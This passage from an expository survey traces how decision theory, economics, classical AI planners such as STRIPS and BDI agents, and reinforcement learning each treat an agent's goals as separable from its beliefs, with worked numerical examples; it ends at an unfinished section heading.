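Many decision theorists concluded that choices reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence the events in question. Baccelli disagrees, and the algebra shows why. If the robot gives rain a probability of 0.3, any rival probabilities 0.3a and 0.7b only have to add up to 1, and infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy that. Now take a cautious robot that thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and judges every act by whichever chance makes it look worse. It uses 0.4 for acts that go badly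 in rain and 0.2 for acts that go well in rain. A rival description now has to satisfy two equations:

0.4a + 0.6b = 1

0.2a + 0.8b = 1

Only a = b = 1 satisfies both, so the choices rule out any rival. Influence over the weather helps too, because an agent that has it also uses different probabilities for different acts.

The argument assumes that being in a particular state changes the value of outcomes by the same factor whichever act the agent chose. This assumption is weaker than Savage's convention, but Baccelli admits that it is of the same sort. The range from 0.2 to 0.4 may reflect the robot's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs. Baccelli also holds that, under the same assumption, the problem has no solution for an agent that simply maximises expected utility, the kind most of the later formal models describe.

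### Jeffrey's single set of propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) dropped Savage's division into states, outcomes and acts. In Jeffrey's theory, everything is a proposition. "It rains", "the parcel stays dry" and "the robot takes the short route" each have both a probability and a desirability, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. The averaging rule that Lewis borrowed for his proof, with Aᵢ standing for the different ways A could be true, is

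Des(A) = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

Each probability is conditional on A, so an act can affect how likely each result is, and a smoker can reason directly about lifespan. The agent also never has to rank an act it considers impossible.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in 1966. One of its axioms relies on a test of whether two incompatible, equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. The test uses a third proposition, C, that is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. The idea is that if "the first or C" is exactly as desirable as "the second or C", the two propositions must be equally probable. The axiom therefore requires the two combinations to be equally desirable for every other such C as well. This axiom is harder to motivate than the rest, and Jeffrey conceded that it "is there because we need it".

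Bolker's theorem determines an agent's probabilities and utilities much less uniquely than Savage's does. The following table describes an agent in two ways, with zero set at the average desirability of everything that might happen.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Other probability | Other desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine weather | 0.4 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.875 |
| Rain | 0.6 | −2 | 0.36 | −3.33 |

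To get the second description, we multiply each probability by 1 + 0.2 × desirability and divide the desirability by the same number. Probability times desirability stays the same in each row, so desirabilities still average as Jeffrey's theory requires. The same conversion applies to every more detailed proposition, and as long as none has a desirability of −5 or below, it never changes which of two propositions the agent prefers. Yet the agent considers rain more likely than fine weather on one description and less likely on the other. In Savage's theory, the two descriptions would imply different preferences between a bet on rain and a bet on fine weather with the same fixed prize, but Jeffrey's agent need not have preferences about such bets.

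If desirability has no limit in either direction, no conversion of this kind works for every proposition, so the preferences determine the probabilities. De Blanc's suggestion of bounding utility to keep expected utilities finite would rule out this condition.

Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, in which preferences do not determine unique probabilities, perhaps because many of them accept only what preferences can establish about a mind. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point, since reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to determine beliefs. He suggests making the probabilities unique by adding conditions on the agent's judgements of which propositions are more likely. Bradley gets the same result by adding conditional propositions to those the agent ranks. Joyce's remedy treats belief as independent of preference, so it gives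 up on recovering beliefs from preferences alone, but it keeps probability and desirability as separate terms.

### When the observer does not know how the agent plans

Savage and Jeffrey studied agents that maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planning method vary as well. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

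They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. This planner is implausible as a theory of a person, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Any planner and reward function that together produce a policy contain enough information to compute it, so the pair can hardly be much simpler than the policy. The planner that ignores its input comes close to that minimum complexity. So does a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic account separately specifies what the person wants and where their reasoning goes wrong, so it contains more information than the policy and is more complex.

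This argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and that length depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the true account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

People nevertheless work out one another's goals every day, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about how others think and what they value. They compare their result to Hume's view that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. For the robot, the extra premise might be that it doesn't systematically choose the worse route. That assumption seems safe for a robot built to deliver parcels, but less safe for a person with an addiction.

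### Agents that refine their values

All these attempts to measure a utility function assume that the agent has one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) considers agents that have not yet fully worked out their values. It uses Jeffrey's framework because that framework lets an agent split any proposition into more specific ones.

Someone might value a week's holiday at 6 and a week at home at 5 without having thought about what kind of holiday they want. They expect that, if they did, they would value either walking or museums at 8 and the other at 4, but they don't know which. Reflection wouldn't change the average, which is still 6, but it would let them choose the holiday they value at 8, so it is worth up to 2 to them.

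London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection always has a positive expected value if it has no disutility and two main conditions hold. The agent must be uncertain how the more specific options will compare. It must also obey a reflection principle, which requires its present valuation of an act to equal the average of the valuations it expects to have after thinking. If each round has some disutility and later rounds bring less benefit, the agent should stop once the next round's disutility would exceed its expected benefit.

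Reflection can also remove a conflict. In one of their examples, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and assume that one's gain is the other's loss. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange. Similarly, someone torn between compassion and honesty may find a way to act that is both more compassionate and more honest, and then doesn't need to decide how much weight to give each value.

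London and Mohseni conclude that treating one's utility function as settled is a substantive choice, and that refining it first can be better. But the arborist appears to have wanted the seeds all along, and to have learned only how that preference applied to dividing an orange. They reply that refining values involves more than learning facts, because extra information can hurt a player in a game, while refinement still brings expected gains in the games they model. This shows that the two can have different effects, but not that the arborist acquired a new final goal. Their ideal agent, which has already considered every possible distinction, has a complete utility function that further reflection would not change.

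The theorem also does not favour any particular values. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand could also gain by distinguishing between ways of counting them. But to decide whether to reflect, such an agent needs probabilities for the utilities it will assign afterwards, so it needs beliefs about its own values as well as about the state of the world.

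## Economics takes preferences as given, from 1932

Savage's theorem turns a person's preferences into a probability function and a utility function, but it does not explain why the person has those preferences. Most economists have left that question to others. The British economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument for doing so in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932).

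### Robbins and the converted pleasure-seekers

Robbins held that economists study how people use scarce means that could serve more than one end, whatever those ends are. He imagined a community devoted to physical pleasure whose members become ascetics under the influence of a preacher like the fifteenth-century friar Savonarola. Vineyard rents fall, and rents rise for quarries that supply stone for churches. Economists can explain both changes with the same theory they used before the conversion, because only demand has changed. Robbins adopted this free combination of knowledge and goals as a rule about what economists study, without claiming to have discovered which kinds of mind are possible.

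Robbins had two reasons for the rule. William Stanley Jevons and some other founders of modern price theory had presented their work with a theory of pleasure and pain, so critics could claim that economics would need rewriting whenever psychology changed. Robbins replied that price theory only needs to assume that people can rank their alternatives. He also thought it was up to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists, to explain why people rank them as they do.

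He also doubted that economists would find any laws of taste. Suppose a researcher had measured the demand for herrings in 1907 and found that a 1% cut in price raised sales by 1.3%. The figure would soon be out of date, since the demand for herrings depends on incomes, transport, cookery and even theology.

Robbins acknowledged that people's valuations also depend on who owns what and on the laws of property, work and inheritance. He took these as given too. Economists can still ask what would happen if a law changed, but they usually assume that people would still want the same things under the new law, an assumption that later critics attacked.

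### Reading preferences from purchases

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even economists who had renounced utility kept "vestigial traces" of it. He proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the first. To be consistent, they must not buy the second basket on another occasion when they could afford the first.

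Suppose bread costs £1 and cheese £2, and a shopper spends £8 on two loaves and three cheeses. The same money would have bought four loaves and two cheeses. The next week bread costs £2 and cheese £1, and the shopper spends £10 on four loaves and two cheeses, although the first basket would now cost only £7. The first purchase reveals a preference for the first basket over the second, and the later purchase reveals the opposite preference, so no single ranking of baskets explains both.

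Hendrik Houthakker proved in 1950 that revealed preference theory is logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory, in which utility numbers record only the order of a person's preferences. According to *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006), economists generally agree that this proof completed Samuelson's programme. Samuelson had been trying to do without utility, but the proof made it look harmless, as a shorthand for consistent buying.

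The method depends on two assumptions that purchases alone can't confirm. The first is that tastes stay the same between observations. The shopper above may be inconsistent, or may have stopped liking cheese. The second is that shoppers know what they are buying. Someone who leaves berries on the shelf may dislike them or may think they are poisonous, so revealed preference can infer goals only by assuming what shoppers believe.

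### Stigler and Becker's music lover

Robbins allowed economists to end an explanation with a change of taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought economists did this far too readily, because "their tastes changed" can explain anything. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Economists would then have to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, including less obvious ones such as the value of a person's time, skills and information.

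Their main example came from Alfred Marshall, who had observed that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it. Marshall treated this as a change in the listener's tastes. Stigler and Becker instead wrote the listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z stands for everything else. Nobody can buy appreciation directly. The listener produces it from time and skill:

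M = f(time spent on music, musical skill)

Past listening and education increase the skill, and the skill makes each hour of listening more productive. The function U never changes.

Suppose an hour of the listener's time is worth £20. A novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs £20. After some years of practice, the same person gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs £10. At the lower price, the listener wants more appreciation. If consumption rises from 10 units a month to 30, listening time rises from 10 hours to 15. If consumption rises only to 15 units, listening time falls to 7.5 hours. Whether practice leads people to spend more time on music therefore depends on how strongly they respond to the lower price.

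Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If a unit of euphoria once took one dose and now takes two, a user who cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to 8 goes from 10 doses to 16. The user takes more heroin despite valuing euphoria the same as before. Stigler and Becker inferred that a tax would only slightly reduce addicts' use of a harmful good like heroin, but would greatly reduce use of a good that becomes more rewarding with practice.

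They explained the conservatism of the old similarly. Adapting to a new way of life requires new skills, and older people have fewer years to benefit from them. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) later generalised the idea by giving each person a stock of "personal capital" from past experience and a stock of "social capital" from the influence of others.

### Is the fixed utility function a discovery?

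Callahan (2001), in an article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objected that Stigler and Becker had merely defined changes of taste out of existence. A little algebra supports him. Let uₜ(x) be the utility that a person appears to get from goods x in year t, and let it change from year to year in any way at all. Now suppose that what the person really wants is a commodity Z, which they produce from goods according to

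Z = uₜ(x)

and that U(Z) = Z. The utility function U is now fixed, every choice is the same as before, and all the change is in the person's "skill" at producing Z. The trick works even for someone who wakes up one morning hating music. It also works for differences between people, if each person has their own production function.

A fixed utility function is therefore a convention, much like Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Stigler and Becker came close to admitting this when they called their hypothesis "trivial", since it is only a call to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible, and wanted readers to judge it by its usefulness. The hypothesis becomes testable once an economist restricts what can count as skill. If musical skill comes only from practice and teaching, someone who suddenly starts to enjoy opera without either is evidence against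 the model. The prediction about taxes depends on restrictions of this kind and does not follow from a fixed U alone.

The convention also affects judgements about welfare. Stigler and Becker held that someone who takes heroin after correctly foreseeing the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped them. That follows if the user has one utility function throughout. If heroin changes what the user finally wants, the earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the addiction was worth it, and the record of doses doesn't show which is right. The same difficulty arises for machines that can rewrite their own goals. Stephen Omohundro later modelled such machines on the economists' agent.

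### Wants that production creates

John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that in rich countries the process that satisfies wants also creates them, through advertising, salesmanship and the example of other consumers. He called this the dependence effect. If firms create the desire for their products, he reasoned, satisfying that desire is weak evidence that producing more makes people better off.

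Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this does not follow. He argued that hardly any wants beyond food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people acquire the rest by living among others. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He added that a single producer can influence tastes but can't determine them. Hayek seems right that a want can matter even if someone else caused it. But he concedes that most wants come from a person's surroundings, and an economist who takes wants as given has no way to study how they arise.

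Stigler and Becker argued that advertising need not change tastes. On their account, it changes what buyers believe, correctly or not, about what a product will do for them. For example, an advertisement may persuade someone who already wants prestige that a necklace will bring it. Advertisers therefore create instrumental goals without changing final goals. This is plausible for necklaces but harder to apply to people who grow up under a different economic system, who may acquire different ideas of what deserves prestige.

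In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviewed evidence that markets and other economic institutions change preferences. He identified several routes, including the norms an institution rewards, the tasks it has people do all day and its effect on how children learn. To separate a changed preference from a changed incentive, he looked for behaviour that carries over into situations where the original incentive is absent. In a 1965 experiment, for example, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and found that within four hours their attitudes had shifted on subjects nobody had mentioned, such as family life.

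Bowles also cites Robert Edgerton's comparison of farmers and herders. Herders valued independence more, which could reflect the demands of herding. But farmers in a mainly herding tribe valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. Their own livelihood can't explain that difference, so they probably picked up the attitude from their neighbours.

Bowles conceded that little of his evidence would convince a determined sceptic. He did not think it was realistic to take preferences as given, but he saw merits in doing so, because it discourages ad hoc explanations and attempts by governments to engineer people's minds.

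His definition of a preference covers any lasting reason for behaviour, including habits, addictions and ways of interpreting a situation. Much of what he counts as a change in preferences could therefore happen without any change in final goals.

### Germany and the fifteen societies

The division of Germany offered a larger test. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005) compared the views of East and West Germans after reunification. East Germans, who had lived under Communism until 1990, favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in what each person stood to gain. The effect was strongest among older people, who had lived under Communism longest. The two groups were converging, and the researchers calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations. That estimate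 now looks optimistic, because a gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before.

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showed that the division was not a clean experiment, because the two regions already differed before the Second World War, and the war and the occupying armies affected them differently. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left were not a random sample, and people who disliked a large state may have been among the most likely to go. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who lived in the East rather than the effect of living there.

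Even the part of the difference that Communism caused may not be a change in final goals. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln also found that East Germans were more likely to think social conditions determine how well people do in life. Two people who equally want hard work to pay off will disagree about redistribution if only one of them thinks poverty is mostly bad luck.

Joseph Henrich, Bowles and colleagues compared behaviour across many more cultures in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). They ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer.

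No society behaved like that. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. These two features accounted for 68% of the variation between groups, while individual differences such as age and wealth explained little. But with only fifteen groups, the result can't show that markets made people more generous.

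The offers also depend on beliefs. A purely self-interested player will make a higher offer if they expect the other player to reject a low one. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half the money. Henrich and colleagues linked this to a local custom under which accepting a large gift creates a debt. Someone who rejects an offer to avoid a debt may value money as much as anyone else.

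### A cause of preferences is not a limit on them

If Communism did change some Germans' final goals, independent formation would fail for them, because the same schools and workplaces that taught them about the world also shaped their goals. Free combination could still hold, just as people can know the same chemistry in Polish or Korean even though their upbringing determines their first language. To refute free combination, a study would have to find a goal that people could not keep, or could not rationally keep, once they knew certain facts. Neither the German surveys nor the ultimatum games was designed to look for one. Convergence between East and West doesn't show whether free combination holds, since shared information or living under the same institutions could have caused it.

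Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013) presents a model that makes this distinction easy to see. Each option has properties, and at any time the agent treats only some of them as reasons for choosing. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. The agent prefers one option to another if the first option's combination of currently relevant properties ranks higher than the second's.

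Suppose a traveller ranks "fast" alone first, no relevant properties second, and "fast and polluting" third. A plane is fast and polluting, and a train is neither.

| What the traveller attends to | Plane | Train | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Nothing relevant | Plane |
| Speed and pollution | Fast and polluting | Nothing relevant | Train |

The traveller may have known all along that planes pollute. The preference changed because that fact started to count as a reason, while the traveller's beliefs about planes and the weighing relation stayed the same.

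Dietrich and List proved that, under a technical condition on which sets of properties can matter together, a single weighing relation explains all of an agent's preferences exactly when two requirements hold. The agent must be indifferent between options that share all the properties it attends to, and its preference between two options must not change when it attends to an extra property that neither has. Preferences can violate these requirements, so the model does rule some out. But an observer who can decide afterward which properties mattered can make the model fit almost any change in preference, a weakness it shares with Stigler and Becker's "skill".

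Advertising, schooling or a conversation with a friend could change which properties the traveller attends to, so the traveller's preferences can have ordinary causes. The two requirements still do not determine the weighing relation. A second traveller with the same knowledge and upbringing could attend to pollution and count it in the plane's favour. Ruling out this second traveller would require a premise about which properties a rational agent must count for or against an option, and Dietrich and List's theorem does not include one.

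## Planning programs take the goal as data, from 1957

Economists took preferences as given because they thought explaining them was someone else's job. The first general problem-solving programs separated goals from knowledge so that a programmer could write one method that worked for many goals, then type in a new goal for each problem.

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created the General Problem Solver (GPS) at the RAND Corporation in 1957. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* followed in 1958. A user gave GPS a starting situation, a goal and a set of operators, the permitted ways of changing one situation into another. GPS then used means-ends analysis. It found a difference between the current situation and the goal and picked an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator could not yet be applied, GPS made meeting its conditions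 a subgoal. For a delivery robot, the difference might be that the parcel is at the depot and should be at a house. Driving reduces that difference but needs a charged battery, so if the battery is flat, charging it becomes the subgoal.

### STRIPS

GPS worked on puzzles and other problems with simple descriptions. A robot that moves between rooms needs many more facts. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, kept the strategy of GPS but described the world in formal logic. Their program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, takes three inputs:

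- **An initial world model**, which is a list of formulas such as "Box 1 is at location a".
- **A set of operators.** Each has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can act, a delete list of formulas that stop being true, and an add list of formulas that become true. STRIPS assumes that everything else stays the same, which gets round the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.
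- **A goal formula**, written in the same language as the world model.

STRIPS first tries to prove the goal formula from the world model. If it succeeds, the goal is already met. If it fails, the unfinished proof serves as the "difference", and STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. It then tries to prove that operator's precondition.

Toy blocks on a table later became the standard teaching example. Suppose block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and four operators are enough to describe its actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

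| Operator | Precondition | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | Holding X, Y clear |
| Put X on the table | Holding X | Holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | X on table, X clear, hand empty | Holding X |
| Stack X on Y | Holding X, Y clear | Holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

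The goal here is "A is on B, and B is on C". Stacking A on B would make the first half true, but the hand must be holding A. It can pick A up only if A is clear, and C is on top of A, so a plan has to begin by unstacking C. The middle column below gives the efficient plan, which also appears in the teaching notes *Blocks World*. The right-hand column gives a plan for the opposite tower, with only the goal line of the problem changed.

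| Step | Goal: A on B, B on C | Goal: C on B, B on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Put C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack B on A |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack C on B |

Fikes and Nilsson did the same thing on a larger scale. Their world model described four rooms off a corridor, three boxes and a light switch high on a wall. They kept the model and operators the same and gave STRIPS three goals: turn on the light, push the boxes together, and go to a place in another room. It found plans of six, four and five steps, each in about one to two minutes. The plan for the light had the robot needlessly climb onto a box and off again before pushing it to the switch.

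A programmer can pair the same knowledge with either goal, but the planner may be better at reaching one than the other. A planner that works on one half of a goal at a time, as STRIPS does, has trouble with the first tower. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B, so the plan has ten steps instead of six. Starting with B on C is worse, because A is then under two blocks. The planner avoids this trouble with the opposite tower if it starts by putting B on A.

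### Newell's knowledge level

In a 1980 lecture to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Newell proposed that knowledge and goals were enough to describe any intelligent system, whatever its program looked like. Engineers already described the same computer at several levels, as circuit voltages, bits or program symbols. Newell added a level above the program, at which an observer describes only the agent's knowledge, goals and possible actions. Under a single law, the principle of rationality, the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. People often predict behavior this way, as when they expect a friend who knows about cars to fix one.

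The two inputs are less separate here than they look. Newell defined knowledge as whatever one can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. That principle refers to goals, so an observer can't identify an agent's knowledge without assuming something about its goals. Similarly, an observer using Savage's theory could not identify any beliefs in someone who cared about nothing. Newell also defined a goal as a body of knowledge about a state of affairs, which differs from the agent's other knowledge only in that the agent tries to bring that state of affairs about. Likewise, the formula "B is on C" is written the same way in a STRIPS world model and in a goal, and it is a goal only because of where the programmer puts it.

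Newell also thought that knowledge and goals often fail to determine what an agent does. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides her rival. Her lover must open one, and will marry the rival if he finds her. The princess wants him to live but doesn't want to lose him to the rival. Even someone who knew everything she knows and wants could not predict which door she will point to.

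A decision theorist would ask how much the agent wants each thing. Newell replied that a complete set of preferences over every situation determines the choice directly, which abandons the attempt to derive choices by using knowledge to connect actions to goals. This seems unfair to Savage's agent, which still needs beliefs as well as utilities to make a choice.

### Intentions as a third component

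Decision theory and STRIPS both leave out the time it takes to decide. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that agents with limited time need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. He treated an intention as a commitment that limits what the agent thinks about next, whereas many philosophers had hoped to analyse it as some combination of a belief and a desire.

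In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because of this intention, he has to decide how to get to the airport, and the intention and his other plans together rule out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, so he only has to compare a taxi with the bus.

An intention can do this only if the agent does not keep reconsidering it. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre, then arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. If they reconsidered, they would choose a concert instead, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans. If the concert would be better by 2 units of utility and reconsidering would lose 3, it is better to go in. Someone with the same beliefs and desires but no plan might reasonably choose the concert. Beliefs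 and desires alone therefore do not determine what a bounded agent, one with limited computation, memory and time, should do, because its earlier decisions also matter. Bratman holds that intentions get their authority from how well planning satisfies the agent's rational desires over time, so they are not a new kind of final goal.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for a program. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent doesn't spend time weighing them. An override lets some of them through if a problem or opportunity looks important enough. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans save no effort, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent ignores changes that matter.

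Programs of this type became known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give a basic loop for them:

1. Read the queue of new events and generate options.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the agent's intentions.
4. Carry out any action that is due now.
5. Take in new events from outside.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled, and any that have become impossible.

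Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind, up to seventy or eighty in all. The agent in charge of the landing order worked out the best sequence and kept to it until every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Under classical decision theory, any change in the wind would have required recalculating the whole sequence, even if every aircraft could still meet its slot.

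Separating the parts also helped the programmers. In a simulation of air combat, changing the pilots' tactics took two months when the tactics were rules in FORTRAN, but less than a day once they were plans in a BDI system. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* describes thirty years of research based on this model.

### Which goals can go with which beliefs?

Rao and Georgeff also wrote a logic for these agents. They start from a decision tree with probabilities and payoffs, turn the probabilities into beliefs and the payoffs into desires, and then replace the numbers with yes or no. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), each world the agent considers possible is a tree of futures, whose branches include the courses of action open to it. Its goals pick out some of those branches, and its intentions pick out those it has committed to follow.

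This logic does not allow every pairing of beliefs and goals. An agent's goals must be consistent with one another, and the agent must believe that it can achieve them. Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper compares three possible conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong realism | If the agent wants to achieve something, it believes that this is an option. |
| Weak realism | If the agent wants to achieve something, it does not believe that the opposite is inevitable. |
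| Realism | If the agent believes something, it also wants it. |

The last condition comes from Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, and sounds absurd if "want" has its usual meaning. In their logic, an agent chooses some of the futures it thinks possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. Its goals therefore include anything it believes it can't avoid. A patient who is sure that a filling will hurt would have pain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by letting the patient also choose worlds they don't think possible, including some where the filling is painless.

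Strong and weak realism both restrict which goals an agent can combine with its beliefs. Under either, a delivery robot that believes it can't deliver its parcel dry can't have the goal of doing so. Bratman similarly holds that nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do. An expected-utility agent has no such restriction. It can still give a dry parcel a score of 10, but the score doesn't affect its choice when the probability of a dry parcel is 0.

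These restrictions exclude only goals that the agent believes are out of reach. If a robot knew everything about its surroundings and could either protect the parcel or soak it, the logic would permit either goal. It is also unclear whether the restrictions apply to final goals. The 1991 paper allows desires to conflict and treats goals as the consistent desires that an agent has chosen to pursue. A robot that believed it could not keep the parcel dry might still wish that it were dry. The 1995 paper also says that desires may be incompatible, but it adopts an axiom that requires them to be consistent.

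Commitments can also affect beliefs. Rao and Georgeff define a "blindly committed" agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A blindly committed air-traffic agent would reject a radar reading that showed its schedule to be impossible, so its beliefs are not formed independently of what it has already decided to do. A "single-minded" agent accepts the reading and drops the plan. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice between these strategies to the designer.

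### How independent is the goal line?

In STRIPS, a user can change the goal without changing the world model, but only to a goal that the model's vocabulary can express. The robot's world model has words for boxes, doors, rooms and whether the light is on. A user can't ask for a warm room without adding a word for warmth and an operator that affects it. The goal formula also describes only the final situation, so STRIPS can't take "never enter Room 3" as a goal, even though it requires no new words.

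Fikes and Nilsson chose STRIPS's vocabulary and operators with their tasks in mind. They included operators for climbing onto boxes and turning on the light because the light-switch task needed both, although the real robot could do neither. They left out an operator for turning the light off, so once it is on, a user can state the goal of having it off, but STRIPS can't find a plan for it.

People who used planners for practical work relied even more on this kind of preparation. Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, observes that practical applications had succeeded only in narrow areas where the goals were fixed and someone could supply all the relevant information beforehand. Relevance depends on the goal, so whoever prepared the information must have had the goal in mind.

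The goal also determines what a planner works out from the information it has. When STRIPS planned how to push the boxes together, it applied only the four operators in the final plan and never explored going through a door. Fikes and Nilsson rejected the alternative of trying every possible action from every situation and using the goal only to check whether the program had finished, because the number of situations would grow too quickly. The essay *Planning Agents* makes this point more generally, calling the formation of beliefs "subservient" to practical reasoning, and finds the same view in BDI designs.

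This guidance does not restrict which goals STRIPS can have, because STRIPS derives it automatically from the goal formula the user types. GPS users, by contrast, had to supply a table of which operators reduced which differences. The vocabulary and operators of STRIPS do limit which goals can be combined with which knowledge. Within those limits, two copies with identical knowledge can stack the same blocks in opposite orders, and no fact about the blocks favours either order.

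Planning programs are good evidence about machines that store the goal separately, but other minds may not store it that way. Newell warned that the division between knowledge and goals at the knowledge level need not correspond to separate subsystems in the program. Rao and Georgeff similarly say that a designer can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without giving it a data structure for each. An observer might therefore describe a person correctly in terms of knowledge and goals even if no process in the brain could change one without changing the other.

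STRIPS also can't be used to test Nagel's suggestion that reasoning can produce new desires, because its operators change only the world model, not the user's goal.

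## Reinforcement learning puts reward outside the agent, from the 1980s

A reinforcement learning agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to maximize the total. It is never given a statement of its goal, whereas a STRIPS user enters one before the program starts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed much of reinforcement learning in the 1980s and later wrote its standard textbook.

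### Reward, return and discounting

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook's 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto add reward to the usual exchange of actions and observations. One step after acting at step t, the agent receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and observes the environment's new state. The process is "Markov" if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

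The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite for an agent that never stops. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

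One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Suppose searching brings 2 cans if the battery lasts, which has a probability of 0.6. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Waiting brings 1 can. A robot with γ = 0, which counts only the next reward, values searching at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0 and waiting at 1, so it waits. If its owner doesn't mind rescuing it, the owner can change the goal by replacing the −3 with 0. The battery is still as likely to die, but searching is now worth 1.2, so the robot searches.

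Reinforcement learning still separates the goal from the facts less than a planning program does. Sutton and Barto's basic formula gives the probability of the next state and the reward together, and the agent usually has to discover both. It learns that a dead battery means a reward of −3 in the same way that it learns how long the battery lasts. An agent that uses Q-learning, a popular method from 1989, stores only an estimate of the return from each action in each state, so, like AIQI, it has no separate term for how the world works.

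### Where the agent ends

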